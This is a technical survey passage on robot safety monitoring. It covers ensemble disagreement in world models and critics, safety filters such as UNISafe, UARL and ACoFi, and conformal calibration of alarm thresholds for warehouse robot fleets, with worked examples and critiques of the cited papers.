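where ℓ(z) is the classifier's output for the latent state z, u the disagreement, ε the threshold and κ a positive constant. A negative margin means failure. Because the value model learns from this margin over whole rollouts, the filter can steer away from situations in which an unfamiliar transition would become unavoidable, instead of reacting only when one is imminent.

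Seo and colleagues give several reasons for not training an ensemble of world models. A world model learns its latent state and its predictions together, so the members' targets would keep changing during training. It also learns by matching distributions, which does not fit the usual way of training an ensemble. A published workaround trains several transition models inside one world model and picks one at random at each step. In the car task, this produced a less accurate filter than the separate ensemble. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty. Its members could agree on a transition that the world model gets wrong.

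Another reason was that world models are large and still growing. On a standard desktop computer, UNISafe produced the latent state and the disagreement in under 0.1 seconds, and the ensemble took 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) later measured 17.42 milliseconds per step with the ensemble and 18.09 for a similar filter without one, using an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The ensemble therefore added no noticeable delay. A transporter moving at 2 m/s covers 3.5 centimetres in 17.42 milliseconds and 20 centimetres in 0.1 seconds, but neither measurement used the kind of computer a mobile robot carries.

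Seo and colleagues could score the filter exactly on the simulated car because they could calculate which states were truly safe. In one version of the task, they trained the world model on 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. The filter's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe ones, was 0.94 with Jensen–Rényi divergence, 0.93 with the plain variance of the means, and 0.83 with the largest variance returned by any ensemble member. A method that estimated how common each pair of latent state and action was in the training data reached 0.92, but fell to 0.77 when it ignored the action.

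In a version with an obstacle in the middle, the training data had 1,000 expert trajectories and 50 random ones. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, an earlier filter that uses the same kind of world model but ignores uncertainty. LatentSafe classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car pointing at the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe in 82% of runs and LatentSafe in 63%. Over all the safe starting positions, the figures were 97% for UNISafe and 98% for LatentSafe. With 500 or more random trajectories, both filters reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, so in this task the ensemble helped only when the data covered failures poorly.

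The next task is closer to warehouse work. A simulated Franka arm, a common laboratory robot, had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories, and the test used 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
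| UNISafe, Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe, largest variance of any member | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| UNISafe, density estimate | 66% | 24% | 10% |

Plain variance led to slightly fewer failures than the divergence, but chance alone would produce a gap of about two percentage points with 1,000 runs each. The difference in unfinished tasks is far too large to be due to chance. Seo and colleagues attribute it to the divergence separating missing knowledge from noise, so that the filter doesn't interrupt the arm merely because contact between blocks is unpredictable. Their explanation is plausible, but the ensemble members in the plain-variance version also learned without a variance output, so the comparison changed the training as well as the score.

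Other baselines did no better. A filter that learned only from successful trajectories, and therefore treated every failure as unfamiliar, failed in 28% of runs. Two methods that lower the value model's estimates for unfamiliar actions, without measuring uncertainty, failed in 33% and 41%. Seo and colleagues also trained a control program with a small reward penalty whenever the ensemble disagreed. It failed in 63% of runs on its own and in 26% with UNISafe checking its actions. This suggests that a firm limit on disagreement prevents more failures than a mild penalty.

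A harder version varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks. UNISafe cut failures from 52% to 22%, with 14% of runs unfinished. This doesn't establish that the ensemble responded to friction, because the results combine all three variations and the differences in size were visible on camera.

Finally, a real Franka arm had to take a block from a Jenga tower without knocking it over. The 720 training trajectories included 90 failures. Seo and colleagues then replayed the actions from 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed, and let each filter intervene. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe. UNISafe also kept working when the target block had a different colour, but stopped the arm when the scene looked very different from the training images. The tower started in nearly the same arrangement every time, so the test covered far less variety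 than a picking arm meets in a warehouse.

All these results assume that the robot starts in familiar conditions and that no unknown disturbance occurs while it works. Seo and colleagues state both assumptions and also warn that the world model can mispredict a transition the ensemble classifies as familiar. In later simulations by Cao and Bansal, UNISafe failed to detect a slippery zone in one task and repeatedly stalled an arm in another.

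## Measuring disagreement among value models

A dynamics model predicts the whole next state, including details that may not affect the task. A value model returns a single number, such as the chance that a pick will succeed, so an ensemble of value models can disagree only about how well the task will go. An alarm based on this disagreement is less sensitive to harmless changes, but also to dangerous changes that the training reward doesn't account for.

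### How a value model learns

The simplest value models predict the result of one action. For Robin's predictor, each recorded pick is labelled a success or a failure, and training moves the prediction towards that label. In longer tasks, the result may come hundreds of actions later. Reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from numerical rewards, deals with this by training a value model to predict the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. This model is usually called a critic, and its estimate for action a in state s is usually written Q(s, a).

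For each recorded transition, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action the robot's control policy would choose there, and γ a discount slightly below 1. Suppose a transporter earns a reward of 1 for delivering a shelf and nothing before that, and γ is 0.99. If the critic's estimate for the next state is 0.80, the target for the current state is 0.792. Learning from one's own later estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn from every transition without waiting for the trip to end.

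Errors spread backwards in the same way. This is worst when the robot learns from fixed records, as An, Moon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. The policy favours actions with high estimates, so a′ is often an unfamiliar action whose value the critic overestimates, and no new experience corrects the mistake.

A team can get a novelty score by training several critics and calculating the variance of their value estimates for the same state and action. An and colleagues tested whether critics disagree more about unfamiliar actions, using ten critics and a simulated running robot. The estimates varied more for random actions than for actions typical of the training data.

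### Three parcels

Suppose three predictors estimate the chance that an arm will pick up and hold each of three parcels. The numbers are invented.

| Parcel | Predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance of the outcome | Part due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoebox | 0.91, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.082 | 0.0001 |
| Roll of fabric | 0.95, 0.40, 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.210 | 0.052 |
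| Half-empty bag | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

The bag's outcome is the most uncertain of the three, yet the predictors agree on it completely, as they do for the padded envelopes that an arm drops half the time. They disagree only on the roll of fabric.

The last two columns separate these kinds of doubt. When an outcome is either success or failure, and m is the mean of the predictions pᵢ,

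m(1 − m) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The left side is the total variance of the outcome. On the right, the average is the randomness predicted by the individual predictors, and the variance is their disagreement. A success predictor therefore needs no separate output for noise, unlike the Gaussian dynamics models. But an alarm that used m(1 − m) as its score would rank the bag above the fabric.

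### What the score responds to

If a warehouse repaints its walls, world models may disagree about what the next camera image will look like. Critics should still agree if they have learned that wall colour has no effect on deliveries. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument for value-based signals in general. But critics trained only on images of grey walls may not have learned to ignore colour, so they may disagree when the walls are blue.

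Value disagreement is also easy to measure. The models all estimate one quantity, so metres and degrees don't have to be put on a common scale, and many reinforcement-learning programs already train two value models, or critics. Training time grows more slowly than the number of critics because a graphics card can run them in parallel. On an RTX 3090, An and colleagues needed 21.4 seconds for 1,000 training steps with two critics and 44.1 seconds with 500.

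The main drawback is that a hazard the reward leaves out does not itself make critics disagree. If a transporter earns its reward for delivering shelves on time, a route that passes very close to people can have the same value as a safe one. An arm that lifts a leaking bottle also earns its full reward. A team could add penalties for such events, but only for those it has thought of, and the critics would need examples of them.

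The scale of the score depends on the reward as well. If a team changes the reward for a delivery from 1 to 100, the standard deviation becomes 100 times as large and the variance 10,000 times, although the critics' disagreement relative to the size of the values is unchanged. The discount factor γ also affects the scale. With a reward of 1 at every step, the highest possible value is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99. A threshold that works for one task can therefore be useless for another, and the team has to set it again whenever the reward changes.

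### Rejecting impossible actions: Text2Motion

*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) presented an early robotics example, a planner in which a language model turned written instructions into sequences of learned skills (picking, placing, pulling and pushing). The language model sometimes proposed impossible actions, such as picking up the table. The value models had no training examples of such actions and occasionally predicted a high chance of success for them.

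Lin and colleagues therefore trained eight value models for each skill on 800,000 simulated attempts, and rejected any action for which the variance of the eight estimates reached a threshold. Each skill counted as a single step, so the models learned directly from successes and failures, without bootstrapping. To choose the thresholds, the team generated 100,000 impossible actions per skill, which didn't need to be simulated because they were bound to fail. The variance was about ten times as large on these actions as on the training data. The team set the threshold at 0.10 for picking and pulling, 0.12 for placing and 0.06 for pushing.

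These thresholds are high for estimates between 0 and 1, since a variance of 0.10 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32. The roll of fabric, with a variance of 0.052, would pass all four tests. The thresholds are suitable for detecting absurd commands, but a picking arm that has to detect unusual parcels would need lower ones.

In simulated tabletop tasks, the complete planner succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners. Lin and colleagues gave every planner the same variance test, so this difference does not measure the test's benefit. In the dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) includes Text2Motion among several ways to make robots more reliable, but uses other signals, inconsistent behaviour and deviations in task progress, to detect failures while a robot is working.

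### Why critics become too alike

With bootstrapping, the critics' targets can remove disagreement that should remain. An and colleagues, like many others, train all critics on one shared target. Apart from a term that encourages varied actions, it is

y = r + γ minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′)

Taking the lowest estimate guards against overrated actions, but it can hide disagreement about later states. Suppose three critics estimate the value of the next state at 0.95, 0.40 and 0.75, with no reward on the way and γ at 0.99. All three then learn a target of 0.40 for the current state, so they will tend to agree there. If each critic used its own estimate, the targets would be 0.94, 0.40 and 0.74. The critics would then disagree about the current state too, which would give the robot an earlier warning.

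*Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) calls shared targets a critical flaw in the usual way of getting cautious value estimates from ensembles, and shows that they can even make the estimates too optimistic. Sharing a target doesn't remove all disagreement, since An and colleagues found higher variance on unfamiliar actions in models that shared one. Even so, independent targets are the better default for an alarm.

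Critics can also be too alike in how their estimates change around the recorded actions. Suppose two critics both assign 0.90 to a pick at a familiar contact point, and both estimates fall by 0.02 for every millimetre the gripper moves left. Ten millimetres to the left, both return 0.70, so they agree even if the records contain no such pick. If the second critic's estimate instead rose by 0.005 per millimetre, it would return 0.95, and the disagreement would reveal the lack of data. More generally, for a small step away from a recorded action, the variance of the estimates is roughly the squared length of the step times the variance of the critics' slopes in that direction.

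An and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training loss. For each recorded action, the software calculates every critic's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the action raises that critic's estimate fastest. The penalty grows with the average cosine similarity between pairs of gradients, which measures how closely they point the same way. The critics still have to fit the recorded data, but the penalty makes their estimates diverge when an action differs even slightly from the recorded one.

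This gradient diversification reduced the number of critics needed to learn a good policy. For a simulated hopping robot, plain ensembles needed 200 to 500 critics on some datasets, while diversified ones needed fewer than 50. Average scores over 18 datasets from three simulated robots were almost the same, at 85.2 with diversification and 84.5 without, where 100 is expert performance. On the dataset that needed the most critics, diversification reduced memory use from 5.1 to 1.8 gigabytes.

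An and colleagues diversified their critics to improve policies, not to detect unfamiliar conditions. Their penalty diversifies only how the critics respond to changes in the action, whereas new packaging changes the state. A team could apply the same penalty to the state inputs, but these experiments don't show whether that would make critics disagree about an unfamiliar parcel.

### Checking a policy before deployment

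*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of critic variance as a detector. Its method, UARL, uses this variance to decide whether a policy trained in simulation is ready for its target environment. The policy doesn't have to run there first, because the only data UARL needs from that environment is some recordings made with another policy known to be safe.

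UARL trains the critics on two sets of simulated data. On normal data, each critic learns to match its own bootstrapped target. On data from a simulation with altered physics, such as a heavier robot, an extra term penalises each critic for matching its target. The critics should therefore agree on normal data and disagree on the altered data. If their variance on the recordings from the target environment is above a threshold, UARL rejects the policy. It then adds the altered data to the normal data, simulates a wider range of conditions and continues training.

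Danesh and colleagues tested this on simulated robots by varying mass, friction or starting noise, one at a time. In the main comparison, they widened the range of masses for a four-legged robot in stages, up to ten times the original mass, and measured critic variance over 100 rollouts. UARL separated familiar from unfamiliar masses at every stage, while two other ensemble methods, PBRL and RORL, did not. The diversified ensemble from An and colleagues separated them well after the first round of further training but rarely after the second, so diverse gradients alone did not make a dependable detector. The paper describes UARL's threshold inconsistently, once as the 5th percentile of the normal variances, which would reject 95% of normal rollouts, and elsewhere as a 95% limit, which is presumably what the team used.

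Over three phases of training, the variance on the target recordings fell while the policy's reward in the target environment rose. A useful gate requires this pattern, but three phases is a small sample, and the additional training could have caused both trends.

The team also used the gate on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. It recorded ten runs with a safe default policy and calculated the critics' variance on them. The variance exceeded the threshold for a new policy trained with between −1 and 1 kilogram of added body mass. After the team widened the range to between −3 and 3 kilograms and trained for another 1,000 steps, the variance on all ten recordings was below the updated threshold. The team widened the range of floor friction in the same way. The approved policy then completed every 60-second trial on concrete, carpet and resin-coated terrazzo, and also coped with a 3-kilogram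 payload. These trials do not show that the rejected policy would have failed.

A warehouse operator could use this method to check a new driving policy against recordings from the site before installing it. A live alarm would have to work from much less data, and Danesh and colleagues did not test one on the real robot.

### What the variance argument assumes

Danesh and colleagues justify the gate with an identity. If μ is the critics' mean estimate, σ² their variance and Q* the correct value in the target environment, then

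average squared error = σ² + (μ − Q*)²

High variance therefore guarantees a large average error. The error can also be large when variance is low, because the critics can share a bias. If the suction cup is torn and the shoebox's true chance of success is 0.30, the variance is still only 0.00007, but the squared bias is 0.37. Danesh and colleagues accept that low variance is not enough to show that conditions are familiar. They assume that variance tends to increase with the distance between the training and target physics, and note that this fails if all critics settle on the same biased estimate. They also assume that small changes in physics have only small effects, which they acknowledge may not hold when objects make contact.

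Danesh and colleagues also make an error in arguing that the critics' variance will reliably detect changes in the physics. They state that any such change alters the correct value by at least a proportional amount, but their proof treats an upper limit on the effect as a lower limit. A slightly heavier shelf that the robot still delivers on time may not change the correct value at all. Even when the correct value does change, the critics' variance stays the same if their inputs are unchanged. The case for critic variance therefore rests on the experiments, which covered only a few physical changes.

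### Comparing a critic with a world model

A robot with one critic and one world model can get a similar signal without an ensemble. Filos and colleagues first take the critic's estimate for the current state. They then use the world model to simulate one step, add the predicted reward to the critic's discounted estimate for the simulated state, and repeat for two steps, three steps and so on. If the critic and the world model were both exactly right, all these estimates would be equal. Their standard deviation is the model-value inconsistency.

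Suppose the only reward comes at the end of a pick, with no discounting. For a familiar parcel, the estimates after zero to three imagined steps might be 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.007. For an unfamiliar one, they might be 0.90, 0.86, 0.70 and 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The robot can calculate the standard deviation before it acts, and planning software often produces most of the estimates anyway.

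Filos and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels in five video games. Inconsistency was low on the training levels and higher on new ones, but it fell on the new levels when agents had trained on more levels. In a small grid world, they left one square out of the training data, and the inconsistency there resembled the disagreement among members of an explicit ensemble. They did not aim to show that inconsistency is a better signal than an ensemble's disagreement, and neither experiment involved a physical robot.

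The signal also depends on how the critic was trained. Some programs, including the widely used Dreamer, train the critic only on the world model's imagined rollouts, which pushes the critic and the world model towards agreement. If the world model wrongly predicts that a torn cup will hold a parcel, a critic trained on those rollouts can learn the same mistake, and the inconsistency may stay low.

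### Comparing a critic with its next estimate

The gap between a critic's estimate and its bootstrapped target is another possible signal. The robot can calculate it only after it has acted and observed the next state. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use it in a safety filter called ACoFi. Their critic estimates how safe the robot will remain if it takes a given action now and the safest available actions afterwards. For training, they measure safety as the distance l to the nearest obstacle. The target is

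R = (1 − γ) l + γ min{l, V′}

where V′ is the critic's estimate for the best action in the next state. The gap is Q − R if that is positive and zero otherwise, so only overestimates of safety count. Suppose the obstacle is 2 metres away, the critic's estimate is 1.5, γ is 0.98 and V′ turns out to be 0.9. The target is then 0.92 and the gap 0.58. ACoFi uses recent gaps to adjust how much safety margin an action needs, and hands control to a backup policy when the margin is too small.

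Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with a filter with a fixed threshold. In one simulation, a car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles, and its speed or steering could vary randomly in ways absent from the training data. The table shows averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

| Conditions | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, ACoFi |
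|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Random speed and steering | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The car reached all its goals with either filter. In a harder simulation with movable obstacles, ACoFi reduced the average number of unsafe steps from 140.1 to 36.0 out of 1,000 when Huriot and colleagues set its target error rate to 20%. The car reached 1.20 goals per run with ACoFi, 1.16 with the fixed threshold, and 5.92 without a filter.

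In these results, "unsafe" means that the critic's estimate fell below a limit, not that the car hit something. The method's mathematical guarantee also concerns the learned estimates, so neither the results nor the guarantee directly shows how many collisions the filter prevents. A gap does not necessarily indicate missing knowledge, since random variation in speed can make the next state worse than the average outcome the critic predicts.

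The gap can also fail to reveal a danger. If the critic overrates the current and next states by the same amount, its estimate matches the target and the gap is zero.

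## Setting the alarm threshold

Turning a disagreement score into an alarm requires a threshold. Text2Motion used 100,000 impossible actions per skill to help choose its thresholds, but nobody can generate every unfamiliar condition a warehouse might produce. Warehouses do have plenty of records of normal missions. Conformal calibration sets a threshold from these records alone and limits how often the alarm will sound on further normal missions.

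### Calibrating on normal missions

The team sets aside n normal missions that it did not use to train the ensemble. It gives each mission one score, such as the highest disagreement at any moment, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If α is the false-alarm rate the site can accept, the threshold is the score with the rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 missions and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The alarm sounds if a new mission scores higher.

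Suppose the new mission is also normal, which makes 100 missions in all, and that the missions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new mission's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks among the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores. Ties can only lower this chance.

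The "+ 1" matters when there are few missions. The plain 90th percentile of ten scores is the ninth smallest, and a new normal mission has a 2 in 11 chance of exceeding it, or 18% instead of the intended 10%. The corrected rank is the tenth, which gives 9.1%, the lowest false-alarm rate that ten scores can guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the correction and therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) calibrated a detector on ten successful runs for each of two real-robot tasks and averaged the results over ten target rates from 1% to 10%, although ten runs can guarantee only the 10% target.

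Even with the correction, 5% is the average false-alarm rate over all the sets of 99 missions that the team might have drawn. The true rate for any one set varies around that average with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and one set in ten gives a rate above 7.9%. With 999 missions, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) found a small gap of this kind in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*. They calibrated the disagreement of an ensemble that predicts pedestrians' movements for a simulated self-driving car, aiming for 4% false alarms, and got 4.4%.

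Calibration does not guarantee any rate of detection. Suppose the software ignored the robot's sensors and gave every mission a random score. Calibration would still limit false alarms to 5% of normal missions, but the alarm would also sound on only 5% of missions across a wet floor. A 5% false-alarm rate also does not make each alarm 95% likely to be correct, since that depends in part on how common real changes are. *SAFE* (2025), a detector for general-purpose robot models, attaches a "nominal confidence" of 1 − α to each failure it flags, which is easy to misread this way.

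Setting a limit on missed detections requires recorded faults. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a monitor for a simulated taxiing aircraft, calibrated on the anomaly scores recorded when the vision system first failed in each run. To limit misses to 5%, the method needs at least 20 such failures. A warehouse could stage 20 runs over a wet floor, but the resulting limit would apply only to similar wet floors.

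### One score per mission

A transporter that measures disagreement ten times a second produces 1,800 scores in a three-minute mission, or 178,200 over 99 missions. Treating each score as a separate calibration point is a mistake, because if 5% of normal time steps exceed the threshold, an average mission contains 90 such steps, and nearly every mission may set off the alarm.

A stricter limit on the fraction of steps that exceed the threshold does not determine how many missions will have a false alarm, because consecutive scores are so similar. If 0.1% of steps exceed the threshold, the average is 1.8 per mission. These steps could be scattered over most missions, or they could form an 18-second stretch in one mission out of a hundred.

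Contreras and colleagues calibrated on one random step from each trajectory. This makes the calibration scores independent of each other, but the guarantee then covers only one random step of a new trajectory. They also trained the ensemble on the remaining steps of the same trajectories, which include close neighbours of the calibration points. This can lower the models' disagreement at those points and make the threshold too low.

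Scoring each mission by its highest disagreement avoids these problems, but a single noisy moment can then determine a mission's score. Seo and colleagues found that this made UNISafe's threshold too high, so that it missed unfamiliar transitions. They used a more tolerant procedure:

1. For each calibration trajectory, find the disagreement that at most a fraction α_trans of its steps exceed.
2. Sort these values across all N trajectories.
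3. Take the value ranked ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α_cal)⌉ as the threshold.

For the simulated block-pulling task, Seo and colleagues used 100 trajectories and set both fractions to 5%, which gives the 96th smallest value. For the real Jenga tower, they had only 30 trajectories and set both fractions to 10%, which gives the 28th.

With probability at least 1 − α_cal, at most a fraction α_trans of the steps in a new trajectory from the same conditions will exceed the threshold. This guarantee suits a filter that can replace a single action and carry on. An operator who used the same threshold but stopped the robot the first time a step exceeded it would get far more false alarms than α_cal suggests, because 90 of a mission's 1,800 steps can exceed it without violating the guarantee. Stopping only at the 91st such step would restore the guarantee, but that would take at least 9.1 seconds, which is much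 too long for a robot approaching its braking point on a wet floor.

The filter's error rates can depend heavily on the exact threshold. In the simulated car task without recorded failures, the calibrated filter classified 5% of unsafe states as safe. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, that share rose to 56%. When they lowered it by 0.3, the share of safe states that the filter rejected rose from 7% to 15%.

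### The alarm load of a fleet

A false-alarm rate of 5% can create a lot of work in a large fleet. If 500 robots each complete 300 missions a day, 5% of those 150,000 missions is 7,500 false alarms. Checking each one for two minutes would take 250 hours of work a day.

Suppose the site can handle 15 false alarms a day. It then needs α = 15/150,000 = 0.0001. The rank k must not exceed n, which requires

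n ≥ 1/α − 1 = 9,999

With exactly 9,999 missions, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one undetected fault in the "normal" records could set the threshold for the whole fleet. The number of false alarms also varies with the calibration set. It averages 15 a day, but one set in ten would give more than 34. With 99,999 missions, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the standard deviation across calibration sets falls from about 15 false alarms a day to about 5.

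This fleet completes 9,999 missions in 96 minutes if it works around the clock. But missions from one morning share the same lighting, goods and traffic, so the team should draw its missions at random from several weeks and from all 500 robots. Even then, the limit applies to the whole fleet, so one robot with a misaligned camera could cause most of the 15 alarms.

A stricter threshold also misses more abnormal missions. Suppose the mission scores follow a normal distribution and a wet floor raises them by three standard deviations. The alarm would detect 91% of the affected missions with α = 0.05, but only 24% with α = 0.0001. Moving the threshold only exchanges false alarms for misses, so a site that can't accept this trade-off needs a score that better separates normal from abnormal missions.

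If the alarm sounds when either a dynamics ensemble or a value ensemble exceeds its threshold, the two detectors' false alarms can add up to 30 a day. Keeping the total at 15 would require α = 0.00005 for each detector and at least 19,999 calibration missions. If both must exceed their thresholds, there can be no more false alarms than either detector would produce alone, but the alarm misses every change that only one of them detects.

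### Turning a stream of scores into one alarm

The highest score is one of several ways to summarise a mission. Suppose the models' disagreement about a transporter is normally 0.02 metres, with isolated spikes to 0.10. Halfway through a three-minute mission, conditions change and the disagreement rises to a new level. The table compares four rules for this case. Each threshold is just high enough to ignore the spikes, and the threshold for the plain sum also allows for slightly longer missions.

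| Rule | Threshold | Delay if the score rises to 0.06 m | Delay if it rises to 0.30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single highest score | 0.11 m | No alarm | 0.1 s |
| Average of the last five scores | 0.04 m | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Sum since the mission began | 40 m | 36.7 s | 7.4 s |
| Sum of the excess over 0.04 m, never below zero | 0.07 m | 0.4 s | 0.1 s |

An alarm based on a single peak score detects a large change quickly but misses a moderate one, because its threshold has to be above every harmless spike. Averaging the scores over a moving window smooths out the spikes but delays the alarm by a few tenths of a second. An alarm based on the plain sum of scores is slow because its threshold has to be above the total for a whole normal mission, and it would still sound for any robot stuck in traffic long enough. Subtracting an allowance at each step and never letting the sum fall below zero removes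 most of this delay, because ordinary scores then don't accumulate.

Experiments with robot arms and a mobile robot show the same pattern, although they used scores other than ensemble disagreement. Römer and colleagues tested detectors on five tasks, three simulated and two real, in which control programs had learned from human demonstrations. A sliding window greatly reduced false alarms compared with judging each moment alone, and delayed detection only slightly. Summing scores over the whole run was sometimes more accurate but much slower to detect failures, and it worked mainly because failed runs lasted longer than successful ones. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, likewise found that a cumulative score usually detected failures only after a successful run would have ended.

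The threshold can also change during the mission. Disagreement may normally be higher while a robot lifts a shelf than while it drives along a clear aisle, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) points out that a fixed threshold ignores such regular changes. *Foresight* (2026) gives a formula for a threshold that follows them:

threshold at time t = μₜ + q σₜ

The alarm threshold at time t is μₜ + qσₜ, where μₜ is the average normal score and σₜ is its usual variation. To find q, the software takes the largest value of (score − μₜ)/σₜ from each calibration run, then a high quantile of those values. Suppose normal scores average 0.05 metres with a variation of 0.01 during lifting, and 0.02 metres with a variation of 0.005 during driving. A q of 3 then gives thresholds of 0.08 and 0.035 metres, so a score of 0.06 would trigger the alarm during driving but not during lifting. Because warehouse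 missions differ in length, t should mark the stage of the task instead of the seconds since departure. The team should also estimate μₜ and σₜ from missions that are not used to find q, as Römer and colleagues did, or the threshold will fit the calibration missions too closely.

Taking a separate quantile at each moment is simpler, but it gives no guarantee about false alarms over the whole run, because every moment adds another chance of one. Römer and colleagues compared the three kinds of threshold for a detector that requires two scores to be high at once. They expressed detection time as a share of the maximum run length.

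| Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band calibrated on whole runs | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Constant, calibrated on whole runs | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Separate quantile at each moment | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

The target false-alarm rates averaged 5.5%, so even the calibrated thresholds flagged more successful runs than intended. One likely reason is that the tests included successful runs with altered objects or starting positions, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated one of the scores on the same runs, although their proof requires separate runs.

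### How exchangeability breaks in a warehouse

The need to recalibrate is clearest when a robot moves to a new site. Xu and colleagues had a two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill, and calibrated their thresholds on successful runs in familiar conditions. They then changed the folding task by crumpling the towel and putting an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and the spill task by giving the robot a green towel. Most of the detectors performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds calibrated on successful runs in the new conditions worked better. In simulation, though, thresholds calibrated before the team shifted a camera by 10 centimetres still worked afterwards.

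Whether those alarms were false depends on the alarm's purpose. Xu and colleagues wanted to detect failures, so they counted an alarm on a successful run as an error, though they note that many of these runs were slow or jerky. If the purpose had been to detect unfamiliar conditions, the alarms would have been correct. Once the operator has accepted the new site as normal, however, the threshold must be reset using new missions from that site. A site with 20 robots, each running 300 missions a day, would complete 9,999 missions in about 40 hours.

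If peak-season congestion lengthens missions from three minutes to six, the disagreement score has twice as long to cross the alarm threshold during each mission. If these crossings are rare and separate, false alarms roughly double, from 15 to 30 a day.

Ageing robots cause a slower drift in the scores, and strict thresholds are especially sensitive to it. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and harmless wear raises them by half a standard deviation. A false-alarm rate of 5% would rise by a factor of 2.5, to 12.6%. A rate of 0.01% would rise by a factor of 6.4, from 15 to about 96 alarms a day.

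The robot's own recovery behaviour can also break exchangeability. If robots slow down after an alarm, others queue behind them, and the calibration missions may contain no such queues. Sinha and colleagues show that their limit on missed detections loosens by the total variation distance between the distributions of conditions at the moment of failure in calibration and in use. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to the same event. The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If the distance between old and new missions is 0.01, the limit rises from 0.0001 to 0.0101, or from 15 alarms a day to 1,515. The actual rate may be lower, but the method does not guarantee that.

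Sinha and colleagues address this by collecting the calibration data with the recovery behaviour already running. In their simulator, the vision system's true error triggered it. A warehouse would need another trigger, such as staff ordering slowdowns at random during calibration.

### Thresholds that adapt

Adaptive conformal inference does without exchangeability by adjusting the threshold as results come in. After each prediction, the software updates the rate it uses to choose the next threshold:

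αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target rate, αₜ the current working rate and λ a step size. The term errₜ is 1 if the score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise. The next threshold is the quantile of past scores at level 1 − αₜ₊₁, or infinity if αₜ₊₁ is zero or below. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, one alarm lowers the working rate by 0.0095 and each quiet mission raises it by 0.0005, so nineteen quiet missions offset one alarm.

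For any sequence of scores, the average after T rounds satisfies

|average of errₜ − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (Tλ)

where α₁ is the starting rate. If that is also 0.05, the share of missions with an alarm must be within 9.6 percentage points of the target after 1,000 missions, and within 1 point after 10,000.

This bound also makes the method dangerous to use for an alarm. The update treats every alarm as an error, which is correct only if every mission is normal. If a coolant leak makes the floor slippery and all scores rise, the first few missions trigger alarms. Six in a row push αₜ from 0.05 to −0.007, and the threshold becomes infinite. Meanwhile, the high scores enter the history and raise later thresholds. In the long run, the alarm sounds on 5% of missions, even if the floor is slippery on all of them. It also sounds on 5% when nothing has changed, because missions without alarms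 lower the threshold until some scores exceed it. The number of alarms therefore doesn't indicate whether conditions are normal.

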